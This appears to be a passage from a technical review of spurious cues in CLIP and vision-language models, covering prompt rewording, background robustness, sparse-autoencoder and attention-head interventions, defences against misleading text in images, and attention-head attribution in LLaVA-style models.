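They started with short class names, made by cutting ImageNet's labels at the first comma. A fuller description restores the rest of the label. Templating averages the embeddings of three versions of the text, such as the name alone and "an image of a" followed by the name. The table shows the change in spurious AUC, with standard errors.

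| Kind of case | Templating | Fuller description | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several meanings | +0.020 ± 0.032 | +0.135 ± 0.028 | +0.151 ± 0.028 |
| Compound nouns | −0.001 ± 0.022 | +0.060 ± 0.020 | +0.055 ± 0.021 |
| Writing in the picture | +0.063 ± 0.033 | +0.068 ± 0.038 | +0.117 ± 0.033 |
| Spurious correlations | −0.002 ± 0.011 | −0.001 ± 0.011 | −0.005 ± 0.012 |

For words with several meanings, the fuller description correctly orders about 13 or 14 more of every 100 pairs. The gain for compound nouns is less than half as large but still three times its standard error. A synonym helps only if it excludes the unwanted meaning, so the benefit varies with the label ImageNet supplies.

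The measured gains may understate how much fuller descriptions help. The search computed relevance for the full class label, including synonyms, so it collected images that score high even against that label. The test therefore probably left out images that falsely match the short name but not the full label.

For writing, neither change has a clear effect alone, but the two together do. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a longer prompt dilutes the influence of short text in the image. The word "iPod" on a note would match the one-word prompt "iPod" almost completely, but only part of a longer sentence.

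Rewording the prompt does not measurably help with spurious correlations. With standard errors of about 0.01, any real gain is probably smaller than 0.02. This makes sense if the original name was already clear, because a second name for a hummingbird does not stop the encoder from using the bird feeder as a cue.

### Larger models and unusual backgrounds

Dreyer and colleagues report that larger CLIP models separated true images from false matches more reliably. Part of this advantage may come from how they chose the images. The search collected images that ViT-B/16 scores too high, so a model with just as many faults, but different ones, would tend to do better on them. The models also differ in training data, as the largest, ViT-H/14, was trained on a filtered collection called DFN-5B, while ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 were trained on DataComp.

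An older study gives a cleaner comparison of sizes for one kind of cue, the background. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran a ViT-B/32 CLIP model trained on LAION-400M on the photographs. For each animal, they kept the backgrounds on which the model was most and least accurate, provided that accuracy varied by more than five percentage points. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 photographs with easy backgrounds and 5,926 with hard ones.

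The ViT-B/32 model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow but 70.91% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy was 87.76% against the sky and 41.84% in trees. These gaps arise partly because Wang and colleagues chose the backgrounds to make this model fail. The results for models not used in the selection are more informative. All the models in this table were trained on LAION-2B. The last column divides the error rate on hard backgrounds by the error rate on easy ones.

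| Encoder | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Drop in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.18% | 53.18% | 20.00 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.23% | 66.27% | 15.96 | 1.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.74% | 73.13% | 12.61 | 1.9 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.81% | 73.32% | 13.49 | 2.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.57% | 76.96% | 10.61 | 1.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, and the drop in accuracy shrinks by almost half from the smallest model to the largest. But the ratio of error rates does not fall. The largest model makes fewer mistakes overall, yet a hard background still nearly doubles them. The larger model is the better choice for someone who needs few errors, but the table is weak evidence that larger models depend less on the background.

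Training ViT-B/16 on LAION-2B, which has about five times as many image-text pairs as LAION-400M, reduced the drop only slightly, from 20.94 to 20.00 points. Better-filtered data helped more. A ViT-L/14 lost 9.39 points when trained on DataComp, compared with 15.96 when trained on LAION-2B.

Agarwal and colleagues dispute that CounterAnimal measures reliance on backgrounds. They computed a heatmap for the class that a ViT-B/16 predicted and checked whether it overlapped more with the animal or with its surroundings. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but they attribute only 6.23% and 7.26% of these errors to the background. Background-driven errors therefore rise from about 2.0 to 3.4 per 100 photographs, while total errors rise by 14.5. In most of the errors, the model confused similar animals, such as labelling a jaguar "cheetah". Differences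 in pose, distance and viewpoint between the two groups of photographs may explain much of the gap in error rates.

However, Agarwal and colleagues' heatmaps probably undercount the influence of the background. When the model makes an error, a heatmap for the predicted class shows what supports the wrong answer, but not what support the right answer has lost. Suppose snow usually gives "polar bear" its lead over a similar animal. On grass, that support disappears, the other animal wins, and the heatmap highlights the bear's body. The method then attributes the error to the animal, although snow would have prevented it.

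Another of their experiments supports this objection. They used an image editor to place objects from photographs of 33 ImageNet classes in front of 20 new backgrounds. The average accuracy of ViT-B/16 was 23.78 percentage points lower on the edited pictures than on the originals. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Flaws in the edited pictures may account for part of the average drop, but backgrounds clearly matter much more for some classes than for others.

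### Text prompts against linear classifiers

Dreyer and colleagues also tested linear classifiers fitted to the embeddings of ImageNet's test images, 50 per class. Text-prompted predictions were less affected by spurious correlations, but the linear classifiers did much better when a word had several meanings or the picture contained writing.

This may be because the methods get their directions differently. Suppose the text embedding of "crane" has a cosine of 0.15 with a direction for long-necked birds and 0.14 with one for construction machines (invented numbers). Pictures of either will then score well, because the word alone doesn't specify which is meant. A linear classifier for the bird learns from labelled examples, and in ImageNet the machines have a different label, so training gives the machine direction a low or negative weight.

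The same dependence on labels makes a linear classifier more vulnerable to spurious cues than a text prompt is. If many labelled hummingbird photographs show a bird feeder and few other photographs do, a feeder helps predict the label, so training increases the weight the classifier gives to feeders. With a text prompt, a feeder raises an image's similarity to the embedding of "hummingbird" only to the extent that the pre-training images and captions linked the two.

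Writing in an image affects text-prompted predictions more directly than it affects those of a linear classifier. Captions often repeat words visible in the image, such as a brand name on a product, so contrastive training pushes the encoder to place such an image close to the embedding of the word. Text-prompted prediction scores images against this same embedding. A linear classifier is unlikely to learn to use the written name of a class unless the name appears in the labelled photographs, but Goh and colleagues confirmed that writing causes errors with both text prompts and linear classifiers.

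The choice of images may exaggerate these differences. The cases of ambiguous names and writing were included because they produced false matches for text prompts, so a classifier that works differently would likely do better on them. The 50 older artifacts are peculiar to ImageNet, whose labels the linear classifiers learned from. If the 57 spurious correlations include these 50, nearly all the evidence that text prompts are more robust comes from cues on which linear classifiers were likely to fail. Wang and colleagues raise the same concern about earlier research, in which CLIP looked robust on test sets built around the failures of ImageNet-trained models. They built CounterAnimal around CLIP's failures instead, and found that ImageNet-trained models were more robust on it.

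An independent comparison supports the result for spurious correlations. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) tested 89 models on groups of images that differ in the spurious cues common to their class. It measured effective robustness, which is how much better a model does on the harder images than its ordinary accuracy would predict. Fitting a linear classifier to ImageNet's labels on top of a frozen CLIP encoder significantly reduced effective robustness. Because the image encoder stayed the same, the loss must come from replacing the text embeddings with learned weights. Different models also tend to have trouble with the same classes. The gaps that spurious cues cause in each class had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models.

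### Discovery through concept circuits

The outlier rule works on the last layer's class token and needs images that score too high. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, instead look for suspicious connections between layers. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the MLP blocks. It converts the input of each MLP block into a few active features, then rebuilds the block's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones. As a result, every feature has one direction that it reads from the residual stream and a set of directions that it writes to later layers. The weight of the connection from feature s to a later feature t is

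weight(s → t) = P(s and t both active) · (Σₗ dₛ,ₗ) · eₜ

where dₛ,ₗ is the direction that s writes into layer l, eₜ is the direction that t reads, and the sum covers the layers in between. The first factor is the share of the data for which both features are active. It reduces connections that look strong in the weights but hardly ever operate.

To search for spurious cues, Chen and colleagues take the feature with the most influence on a class's score and list the earlier features that feed into it. They count how often each earlier feature is active alongside it in images of the class from ImageNet and two other collections. They call a strong connection spurious if the two features are rarely active together, and call the earlier feature causal if they often are.

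In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet's labels, this procedure found the cue "graffiti" for the class "freight car" and "bird feeder" for "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues had found matching artifacts by another method, so these cues are more likely to be real properties of ImageNet-trained models. Because this model has no text encoder, the results are not evidence about text prompts.

Chen and colleagues included CLIP in a check of the circuits. Mean-ablating the ten features with the highest weights for a class lowered mean accuracy over 50 ImageNet classes from 60% to 22%. Accuracy was 66% after ablating random features and 50% after ablating features chosen by co-activation alone. The weights evidently identify features that matter to CLIP's output, but the check does not test whether features classed as spurious really are spurious.

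Like the outlier rule, this method misses cues that nearly always accompany the class. Water behind a duck would have a strong connection and a high frequency, so Chen and colleagues' method would classify it as causal. They acknowledge that their graphs do not fully capture causal relations and that a person still has to interpret the features. The transcoder also approximates only the MLP blocks and reflects attention indirectly, even though the direct contributions to CLIP's embedding come mostly from attention heads.

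Comparing a model's accuracy on images with and without an attribute can reveal a cue present in most of a class's images, as long as enough images lack it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) ranks the attributes visible in each class's images by this difference in accuracy. For a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, this method identified a baby's face as a spurious cue for "baby pacifier". The paper also cites an earlier example from a model trained on ImageNet, which recognised 55% of Rhodesian ridgebacks overall but only 24% of those without a collar. Such a gap could also come from another difference between the images, such as the dog's pose or distance from the camera.

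### Error, ambiguous question or surprising cue

A flagged latent may indicate a fault in the model, a fault in the prompt or no fault at all. If a building site scores high for "crane", the prompt is at fault because it is ambiguous, and it can be changed to "a crane, a long-necked wading bird". If building sites still score as high as birds, the model is at fault, because the new prompt does not describe them.

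Compound nouns are harder to classify. Most English speakers would take "Egyptian cat" to mean a kind of cat, so a high score for a picture of a pyramid would be an error, probably in the text embedding. A bronze cat from an Egyptian tomb is less clear, because the phrase could describe it. The category therefore probably includes both model errors and ambiguous names, and the counts do not show how many there are of each.

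Whether matching an image by its written words is an error depends on what the user wants. Someone searching a photo collection for "iPod" may be glad to find a picture of the word, but someone who wants to know which object is on the table will consider the same match an error. In the apple example, the classifier could only choose among the labels it was given, which probably didn't include "an apple with a note that reads iPod". Adding this label would show whether the image embedding also contains the apple and the note, or whether the written word has displaced them. Labeling the dog a piggy bank is more clearly an error, because no meaning of "piggy bank" includes a dog next to dollar signs.

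Some flagged cues are surprising without being a problem. A latent for image captions or for pairs of similar-looking objects may match no label on the list and still contribute sensibly to a score. Such a cue becomes a problem if it changes which answer scores highest, or if the answer would change in a picture of the same object without the cue. High relevance alone doesn't show that either is true.

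Whether a prediction is correct also does not show whether the model used the cues a person would. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' examples, CLIP correctly labels a water ouzel, a bird that lives along streams, but the heatmap falls on the surrounding water, which would also support the label for a different bird at the same stream. The jaguar was wrongly labelled "cheetah", but the heatmap falls on the animal, where a person would also look.

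## Testing and removing a cue by intervening on components

Each description in the catalogue of unexpected cues is a hypothesis. The reviewer may have misjudged what activates the latent. Or the description may be right, but the rest of the embedding outweighs the latent, so the answers hardly depend on it. Finding out requires changing the cue and checking whether the output changes.

### Changing the image and changing the model

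Researchers can test a cue by editing the image or the model. Making a photograph redder tests whether redness affects the model's answer, regardless of which components represent redness. But an edit usually changes more than intended, since strengthening the red channel also alters the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin. Removing a component tests whether the answer depends on that component, but not whether the component is labeled correctly.

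Combining the two is more informative. Let d be the accuracy a model loses when the cue is added to its pictures, and d′ the loss from the same edit after the component has been removed. The removal then eliminates this share of the cue's effect:

1 − d′/d

For example, if adding a watermark normally lowers accuracy by 10 points but by only 4 after an ablation, the ablation eliminates 60% of the watermark's effect. This test needs two controls. One is to remove the same number of random components, which shows how much any disturbance would have changed the answers. The other is to measure how much the ablation lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, because a model whose answers don't depend on its input would also be unaffected by watermarks.

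Researchers can also turn a component up instead of removing it. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the residual stream of a ViT-B/32 CLIP model. They set one latent at a time to a very high value on every patch and measured how CLIP's probabilities over a 5,000-word vocabulary changed. Their steerability score squares the change in each word's probability, so it is high when a latent moves a lot of probability to a few words.

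Of 12,000 latents sampled from the last layer, 1,322 passed their threshold, and about 100 of those moved nearly all the probability to a single word. A "dragon" latent did this for "dragon". An "apache" latent spread probability over words such as "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue", which suggests that it represents the helicopter. Most latents had little effect or spread their effect over many words. Joseph and colleagues suggest that some of these latents do not influence the output, that others work only in combination, or that the vocabulary lacks the right word.

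Increasing a latent's activation tests its label, because the words that gain probability come from the model's output rather than from a person looking at the images that activate it most. However, the researchers raised the activation until further increases made no difference. The result therefore shows the latent's effect at an extreme setting, and its effect in an ordinary photograph may be much smaller.

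### Averaging out location heads on Waterbirds

Waterbirds suits this kind of test because both kinds of bird appear on both backgrounds. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, which is the model's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

Gandelsman and colleagues read the text descriptions that TextSpan assigns to each attention head, manually selected every head that seemed to encode a geographical location or a type of place, and replaced those heads' direct contributions with averages. The table shows accuracy before and after the replacement.

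| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86.1% → 80.5% | 63.5% → 81.6% | 45.6% → 57.5% | 96.1% → 94.3% | 76.7% → 83.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | 93.1% → 92.1% | 66.2% → 77.8% | 47.7% → 72.9% | 94.8% → 94.9% | 73.1% → 84.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | 69.8% → 62.3% | 37.2% → 43.3% | 71.0% → 87.9% | 96.4% → 98.0% | 77.0% → 84.1% |

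In ViT-L/14, accuracy on the worst group, landbirds on water, rises from 47.7% to 72.9%. As a control, the researchers averaged out ten random heads in each of five trials and kept the best result, 57.7%. Using the best of five makes the control demanding, but the result also shows that an arbitrary choice of heads can raise worst-group accuracy by ten points.

One possible reason is that an ablation can shift the model's predictions towards one class. If the model predicts "landbird" more often, its accuracy on landbirds on water improves even if it relies on the background as much as before. In ViT-L/14, accuracy on waterbirds on land also rose, by 11.6 points, and accuracy on the two groups on their usual backgrounds barely changed, which shows that the improvement did not come from such a shift.

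The ablation roughly halves the effect of the background in all three models. Averaged over the two kinds of bird, the accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds falls from 29 to 15 points in ViT-H/14, and from 37 to 18 points in both of the smaller models. Worst-group accuracy improves much less in ViT-H/14, from 37.2% to 43.3%, against 37.0% for the best random ablation. This measure also reflects the model's tendency to predict "landbird" too often on any background. It recognises only 69.8% of waterbirds even on water.

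By this measure, averaging out the location heads removes about half of the background's effect in all three models. It does not correct ViT-H/14's general preference for "landbird". Once water no longer supports "waterbird", that preference causes more errors, and accuracy for waterbirds on water falls by 7.5 points. Adding a small constant to the score for "waterbird" might correct the preference without changing any head.

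The other half of the background's effect must come from parts of the embedding that the ablation did not change. Choosing heads by hand makes some omissions likely. For example, the top descriptions for layer 23, head 5 in ViT-L/14 include "Flowing water bodies", "Intertwined tree branches" and "A meadow". These describe what distinguishes the backgrounds in Waterbirds, but a person looking for location heads could easily label the head as nature or plants instead.

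The later layers do not run again after this ablation, so self-repair cannot compensate for it. However, the bird's part of the embedding may still contain background information that earlier layers mixed in.

Gandelsman and colleagues measured the benefit on a task where location is only a distraction. The same heads help when the user wants to know the location. When Madasu, Lal and Howard removed location heads, the model became worse at naming countries. Removing these heads therefore suits a classifier that will only sort birds, but would be a poor permanent change to a general image search.

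### Switching off sparse latents for backgrounds and hair colour

Joseph and colleagues also tried to remove the background from Waterbirds, using SAE latents instead of whole heads. They did not read any labels. They divided the training images by whether the cue was present and selected every latent j with

average activation with the cue > average activation without it + τ

They set these latents to zero in one layer at a time and let the later layers run as usual. For each layer, they tried many values of τ on validation images and kept the best-performing ones. The strict rule for choosing them considered both overall and worst-group accuracy. A relaxed rule allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4% if that helped the worst group.

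The second dataset was CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The model had to classify people as male or female, and the spurious cue was blond hair. The table shows the best worst-group accuracy for each dataset.

| Dataset | Intact model | Strict rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, hair colour | 77.78% | 81.11% | 86.67% |
| Waterbirds, background | 22.43% | 24.61% | 36.60% |

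On CelebA, switching off random latents under the strict rule left worst-group accuracy at 77.78% in every layer. Switching off the model's own neurons, selected in the same way, never raised it above 78.89%. The latents therefore separate hair colour from the rest of the face better than neurons do. The gain under the strict rule is small, though. All the reported worst-group values are multiples of 1/180, so the group probably has 180 images and the gain would be six of them. The more convincing result is that the best SAE improved worst-group accuracy in all 12 layers.

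On Waterbirds, the strict rule barely helped. The paper's summary table looks slightly better than the detailed results because, for the same layer, it lists an overall accuracy of 71.95% and a worst-group accuracy of 24.61% that come from two different SAEs. The first SAE lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.65%, and the second left overall accuracy almost unchanged at 68.99%.

The location heads produced much larger gains, but the two studies used different models, and this ViT-B/32 performed far worse on Waterbirds before any intervention. The interventions also differ, since zeroing latents in an early or middle layer leaves later layers able to compensate or to recover the background from patches where other latents still encode it. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse cues such as landscapes are best removed in early layers, before the model mixes them with other features, while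 local cues such as hair can be removed later. The best layers fit this pattern (2 and 5 for backgrounds, 7 to 9 for hair), but two datasets are too few to establish it.

### Redness in a skin-lesion classifier

Dreyer and colleagues changed both the images and the model in a medical test. They trained a linear classifier to separate melanoma from other skin lesions, using embeddings from WhyLesion-CLIP, a CLIP model adapted to close-up photographs of skin lesions. The training data were 3,629 images of melanoma and 4,000 of other lesions from the public ISIC 2019 collection. Two of the SAE latents most relevant to the classifier's output, with mean relevance of 4.9% and 2.8%, responded to red or pink backgrounds.

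To test whether redness mattered, they doubled the red channel of the test images, capping each pixel at the maximum. Accuracy on melanoma fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. Redness evidently makes the classifier less likely to predict melanoma. Average accuracy, with both kinds of lesion weighted equally, fell only from 74.3% to 71.4%, which obscures the doubling in the share of missed melanomas, from about 20% to 40%.

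The repair changes the classifier's training data without changing any pictures. It has three steps:

1. Take the non-melanoma images and separate those in which the red latent, number 2703, is strongly active (above 2.5) from those in which it is weak (below 1.0). Its average activation is 1.17.
2. Subtract the average embedding of the second group from that of the first. The result, u, is the red direction.
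3. During training, replace each embedding x with x + α(p − 0.5)u, where p is a random number between 0 and 1 and α is 0.5.

Using only non-melanoma images keeps the difference between melanoma and other lesions out of u. The third step moves each embedding a random distance towards or away from red, up to a quarter of u, without changing its label. This makes redness a less reliable guide to the diagnosis.

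The effect on the classifier can be worked out. The shift adds α(p − 0.5)(w · u) to the classifier's score, where w is its weight vector. This addition is zero on average and has a variance of α²(w · u)²/12. For small shifts, it raises the expected training loss of a logistic regression by about

s(1 − s) · α²(w · u)² / 24

where s is the probability that the classifier assigns to melanoma. The extra loss is zero only if w · u is zero, which means that the classifier ignores the red direction. Training therefore pushes the weights towards ignoring red, and doubling α makes this pressure four times as strong. In line with this, Dreyer and colleagues found that larger values of α made accuracy less sensitive to added red.

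Doubling the red channel lowered melanoma accuracy by 20.6 points (standard error 2.1) before the repair and 5.1 points (2.0) after it, so the repair eliminated about three-quarters of the cue's effect. The repaired classifier was trained to disregard one direction in the embedding, so most of the original loss must have depended on that direction rather than on the changes in brightness and contrast that doubling the red channel also causes.

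The direction u may contain more than redness. Images with a strongly active red latent may also differ from the others in the camera, the clinic or the patient's skin tone. u includes any such differences, so the classifier learns to disregard them along with the colour.

Some redness is also medically relevant. After the repair, both colour latents had less influence, and latent 2703 counted in favour of melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues consider this valid if the latent responds to the lesion itself, because some melanomas lack dark pigment. Neither their edit nor their latent distinguishes a red lesion from red surroundings. Recolouring only the skin around each lesion would separate the two, and a classifier that had lost only the shortcut should give the same answer before and after the recolouring. The paper's text also reports how much accuracy each classifier loses under added red,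 but not how much the repair reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

The image encoder encodes redness exactly as before, so anyone who fits a new classifier to the same embeddings has to repeat the repair. Fine-tuning the encoder would avoid this, but it could also change features that other classifiers depend on.

### Suppressing writing in images

Written text is the easiest cue to test because researchers can add any word to any picture. Joseph and colleagues pasted misleading words onto images from 100 ImageNet classes and selected the last-layer latents that were more active with the words than without them. To catch latents this comparison had missed, they added every latent whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with that of a selected latent. This gave 495 of 49,152 latents, about 1%.

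They set these latents to zero and tested the model on three collections of pictures with misleading text. RTA-100 has 1,000 images. The other two, PAINT (110 images) and Disentangling (171 images), show household objects with sticky notes. Accuracy rose from 66% to 72% on RTA-100, from 63% to 67% on PAINT, and from 54% to 79% on Disentangling. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

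The gains are similar to those of Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that leaves the image encoder unchanged and places a learned token before each class name in the prompt. Defense-Prefix reached 73%, 66% and 83% on the same sets. Combining the two methods gave 88% on Disentangling but no improvement over the better single method on the other two sets. The two defences therefore overlap considerably, even though one acts on the image and the other on the text.

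Liu and colleagues suppress whole attention heads in the last fifth of the layers. One version of their method selects heads by low clarity scores, and the other selects them by how much of their latents' attribution falls on pasted words. In the selected heads, they change the class token's attention weights so that the token gives weight α to itself and divides the remaining 1 − α among the patches in the original proportions. They set α to 1, so these heads can no longer pass anything from the patches to the class token.

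The table gives average accuracy over five models, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. Dyslexify is an earlier method that finds text-reading heads by how strongly they attend to writing. For the last column, an image editor added neon signs, billboards, watermarks and other realistic text to the images. "Gated" versions suppress a head only when its output is unusually large.

| Method | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Generated text |
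|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Heads chosen by clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Heads chosen by attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |
| Clarity, gated | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 74.8% |
| Attribution, gated | 81.2% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 70.5% | 76.2% |

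Both versions do better than Defense-Prefix on every set of misleading pictures, but the SAE latents did not. The comparison with the latents is indirect, since they came from a single, smaller model.

The paper's abstract reports that accuracy on ordinary images falls by at most 1%, which is true of the averages but not of every model. In ViT-bigG/14, switching off the heads chosen by clarity lowers accuracy by 3.3 points according to the detailed results, or 2.9 according to the main text. Gating reduces the loss to 0.4 points. It measures the length of the vector that each head adds to the class token, and switches the head off only if that length exceeds its mean on pictures without text by θ standard deviations. Gating protects less well on every dataset, and it requires labels because Liu and colleagues choose θ for each model by maximising accuracy on pictures with misleading text.

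In one control, replacing the pasted words with scrambled letter shapes hardly changed the ranking of heads in ViT-B/16 (rank correlation 0.978) and changed it moderately in ViT-H/14 (0.794). The selected heads thus respond to the look of writing whether or not it is readable. In ViT-B/16, even a blank or solid border in place of the text predicted fairly well which heads were worth suppressing, so some of that model's "text-reading" heads may respond to anything along the edge of a picture.

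The clarity score relies on CLIP rating pictures as dissimilar when they share only their writing, but CLIP places pictures with the same word close together. When the images used for scoring contained only five different words, the correlation between a head's clarity and the benefit of suppressing it fell from 0.611 to 0.166 in ViT-B/16 and from 0.280 to zero in ViT-H/14. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, which was trained without text, avoided the problem.

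A simpler method that doesn't use a dictionary also ranks heads well. Liu and colleagues computed the share of each head's gradient that falls on the text, and this predicted the benefit of suppressing a head better than their own attribution score did (0.654 against 0.569 in ViT-B/16). The dictionaries are most useful for the clarity score, which requires no pasted text and was the best predictor, at 0.712.

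All of these defences are likely to make the model worse at reading. The loss has little effect on accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, because naming an object rarely requires reading. Someone searching a photo collection for a brand name or a street sign would notice it much sooner.

### When removing a component changes nothing

The interventions described so far changed the output. A 2026 study of vision-only transformers for chest X-rays found attention heads that attend to annotations on the images, but ablating these heads did not significantly change classification (p = 0.340 and 0.532). This result does not establish that the annotations are harmless.

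A p-value of 0.340 means that if the ablation had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about a third of the time. It does not limit how large the effect could be. Suppose an ablation changes the answers for 16 of 400 X-rays, making 10 correct answers wrong and 6 wrong answers correct. The p-value is about 0.45, and the net loss is one percentage point even though 4% of the answers changed. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of one point to a loss of three. To show that a cue is harmless, researchers need to decide in advance how large an effect would matter and then show that the whole interval lies below it.

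Overall accuracy can also hide a cue that changes many answers, as it nearly did for the skin lesions. If annotations make the model report a disease more often, they raise accuracy on sick patients and lower it on healthy ones, and the two changes partly cancel. An annotation that accompanies the same diagnosis in the test data as in the training data will look useful or neutral, but it causes errors when that link breaks, for instance at another hospital. Waterbirds reveals the effect of backgrounds because its makers deliberately broke the link between bird type and background in the test images.

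A null result may also mean that the ablation removed the wrong components. Attention shows where a head gets its input, but not what it passes on. Liu and colleagues note this problem with Dyslexify, since a head can attend strongly to a patch with writing without passing on information about the writing. Other heads may also carry the same information, and if the later layers run again after the ablation, they can compensate for the loss (self-repair).

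Editing the images is a better first test because it covers all these routes at once. Researchers could add and erase annotations on X-rays of both sick and healthy patients and count how often the diagnosis changes in each group. If the edits make no difference, there is little reason to look for the heads. If the edits change the diagnosis but ablating the heads doesn't, the cue reaches the output by another route.

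### What each repair requires and what it can damage

All of the repairs require someone to know the cue beforehand, but they differ in the other information they use.

| Repair | Information required | Measured cost | Ability at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging out location heads (Gandelsman and colleagues) | Text labels for heads, and a person to select them | Up to 7.5 points for waterbirds on water | Recognising places |
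| Zeroing latents for backgrounds or hair (Joseph and colleagues) | Training images marked for the cue, and validation images marked for cue and class | Up to 4% in other groups under the relaxed rule | Describing scenery or hair |
| Random shifts along the red direction (Dreyer and colleagues) | A latent that follows the cue, and labelled images for retraining | Not stated for unaltered images | Using the colour of the lesion |
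| Zeroing latents for writing (Joseph and colleagues) | Pictures with and without pasted words, and labels for tuning | 0.7 points on ImageNet | Reading |
| Redirecting attention in text-reading heads (Liu and colleagues) | Unlabelled images for the clarity version | 1.0 point on average, 3.3 in the largest model | Reading |

The last method comes closest to working without labels, but only because the dictionary's latents for writing can be recognised by their low clarity. Red skin and lakes have no such distinguishing feature, so a search for them has to start from a person's suspicion or a flagged latent.

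The repairs also differ in how easily they can be undone. Ablations and changes to attention are applied while the model runs, so a user can turn them on for one task and off for the next. Retraining the skin-lesion classifier changes its weights, but the classifier has only one purpose, and the encoder can still be used for others.

Removing a component is usually the wrong remedy for ambiguous words and compound nouns, the largest groups in the catalogue. Switching off the latent for construction machines would stop building sites from matching "crane" when the user means the bird, but it would also make the model worse at finding construction machines. A fuller prompt fixes the mismatch without that harm.

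## Attribution in vision-language models that generate text

The cues and repairs described so far concern a single score, either CLIP's for a text or a linear classifier's for a label. A model such as LLaVA instead passes the encoder's patch tokens to a language model, which generates an answer. A cue in the encoder may not affect that answer, and the language model can introduce its own errors.

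### From one score to a sequence of words

A language model generates one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model has a residual stream like that of CLIP's encoders, but its input includes the image tokens, the question and the text generated so far. The last token's vector after the final layer determines the logits for the next token.

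That vector is a sum, so one can split it into direct effects, as with CLIP's final embedding, but the terms can no longer be traced directly to the image. Suppose a model is asked what colour the banana is and answers "yellow". The last token may have taken the colour from the image tokens or from the word "banana" in the question. That word could have picked up the colour from the image in an earlier layer, or from what the language model learned about bananas. In the last two cases, a late head moves "yellow" from one text token to another, and its direct effect can be the same. *Intervene-All-Paths* (2025) therefore searches separately for heads that carry information from image to text and heads that carry it between text tokens. Longer answers add another complication because each generated word becomes part of the input for the next, so an early mistake can cause later ones.

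The image tokens also change as they pass through the language model. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a sparse autoencoder trained only on the vision encoder does not show how the language model interprets the features it receives. Its solution is to train the projector between the two networks so that the projector's outputs fit a dictionary learned from text. This makes the image tokens interpretable in a model trained this way, but does not explain a model already in use.

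The language model's learned patterns can even produce an answer when there is no image. *Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) reports that leading models described images they had not been given and scored strikingly high on general and medical image tests without seeing the images. Scores fell markedly when the models were instructed to guess, so the result of a no-image test depends on how the prompt is worded.

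*Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image to label some as "mirage-like", then tests whether the model's internal vectors predict the label. The label is only a proxy for ignoring the image, because a model that correctly read a banana's colour from a picture would also answer "yellow" without it. A picture of a green banana would show whether the model was reading the image or relying on the usual colour of bananas. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, note that studies of this language bias often reach conflicting conclusions, which they attribute to the difficulty of tracing the bias through the model.

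### Attributing the answer to attention heads

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured which attention heads in the language model carry image information into the answer. They asked ten open models to name the main object in a photograph with a single word, which reduces the answer to one logit. For each model, they used 200 COCO photographs whose main object it had named correctly.

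To block a head, they replaced its keys and values for the image tokens with averages. Keys determine how much attention a token attracts, and values determine what it passes on, so the head could still attend to the image positions but received no information specific to the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, and when they blocked one at a time, in 80% of cases no single head accounted for more than 5% of the difference in the logit.

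The researchers therefore blocked many heads at once, in many different combinations, and fitted a linear model to the results:

predicted logit = b + Σₕ θₕxₕ

Here xₕ is 1 if head h is intact and 0 if it is blocked. Kim and colleagues rescale the logit so that it equals 1 when every head is intact and 0 when every head is blocked. The fitted coefficient θₕ is head h's contribution. They call the method head attribution.

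A simplified case shows why this finds heads that single removals miss. Suppose two heads both carry the word "dog", and either one alone is enough for a logit of 1. Blocking either one alone changes nothing. But if each head is blocked in half of the runs, the average logit is 1 when the first head is intact and 0.5 when it is blocked, so its coefficient is 0.5. The second head gets the same coefficient, so both heads get credit even though the linear model fits imperfectly. It predicts a logit of 1.25 with both heads intact and explains only two-thirds of the variance.

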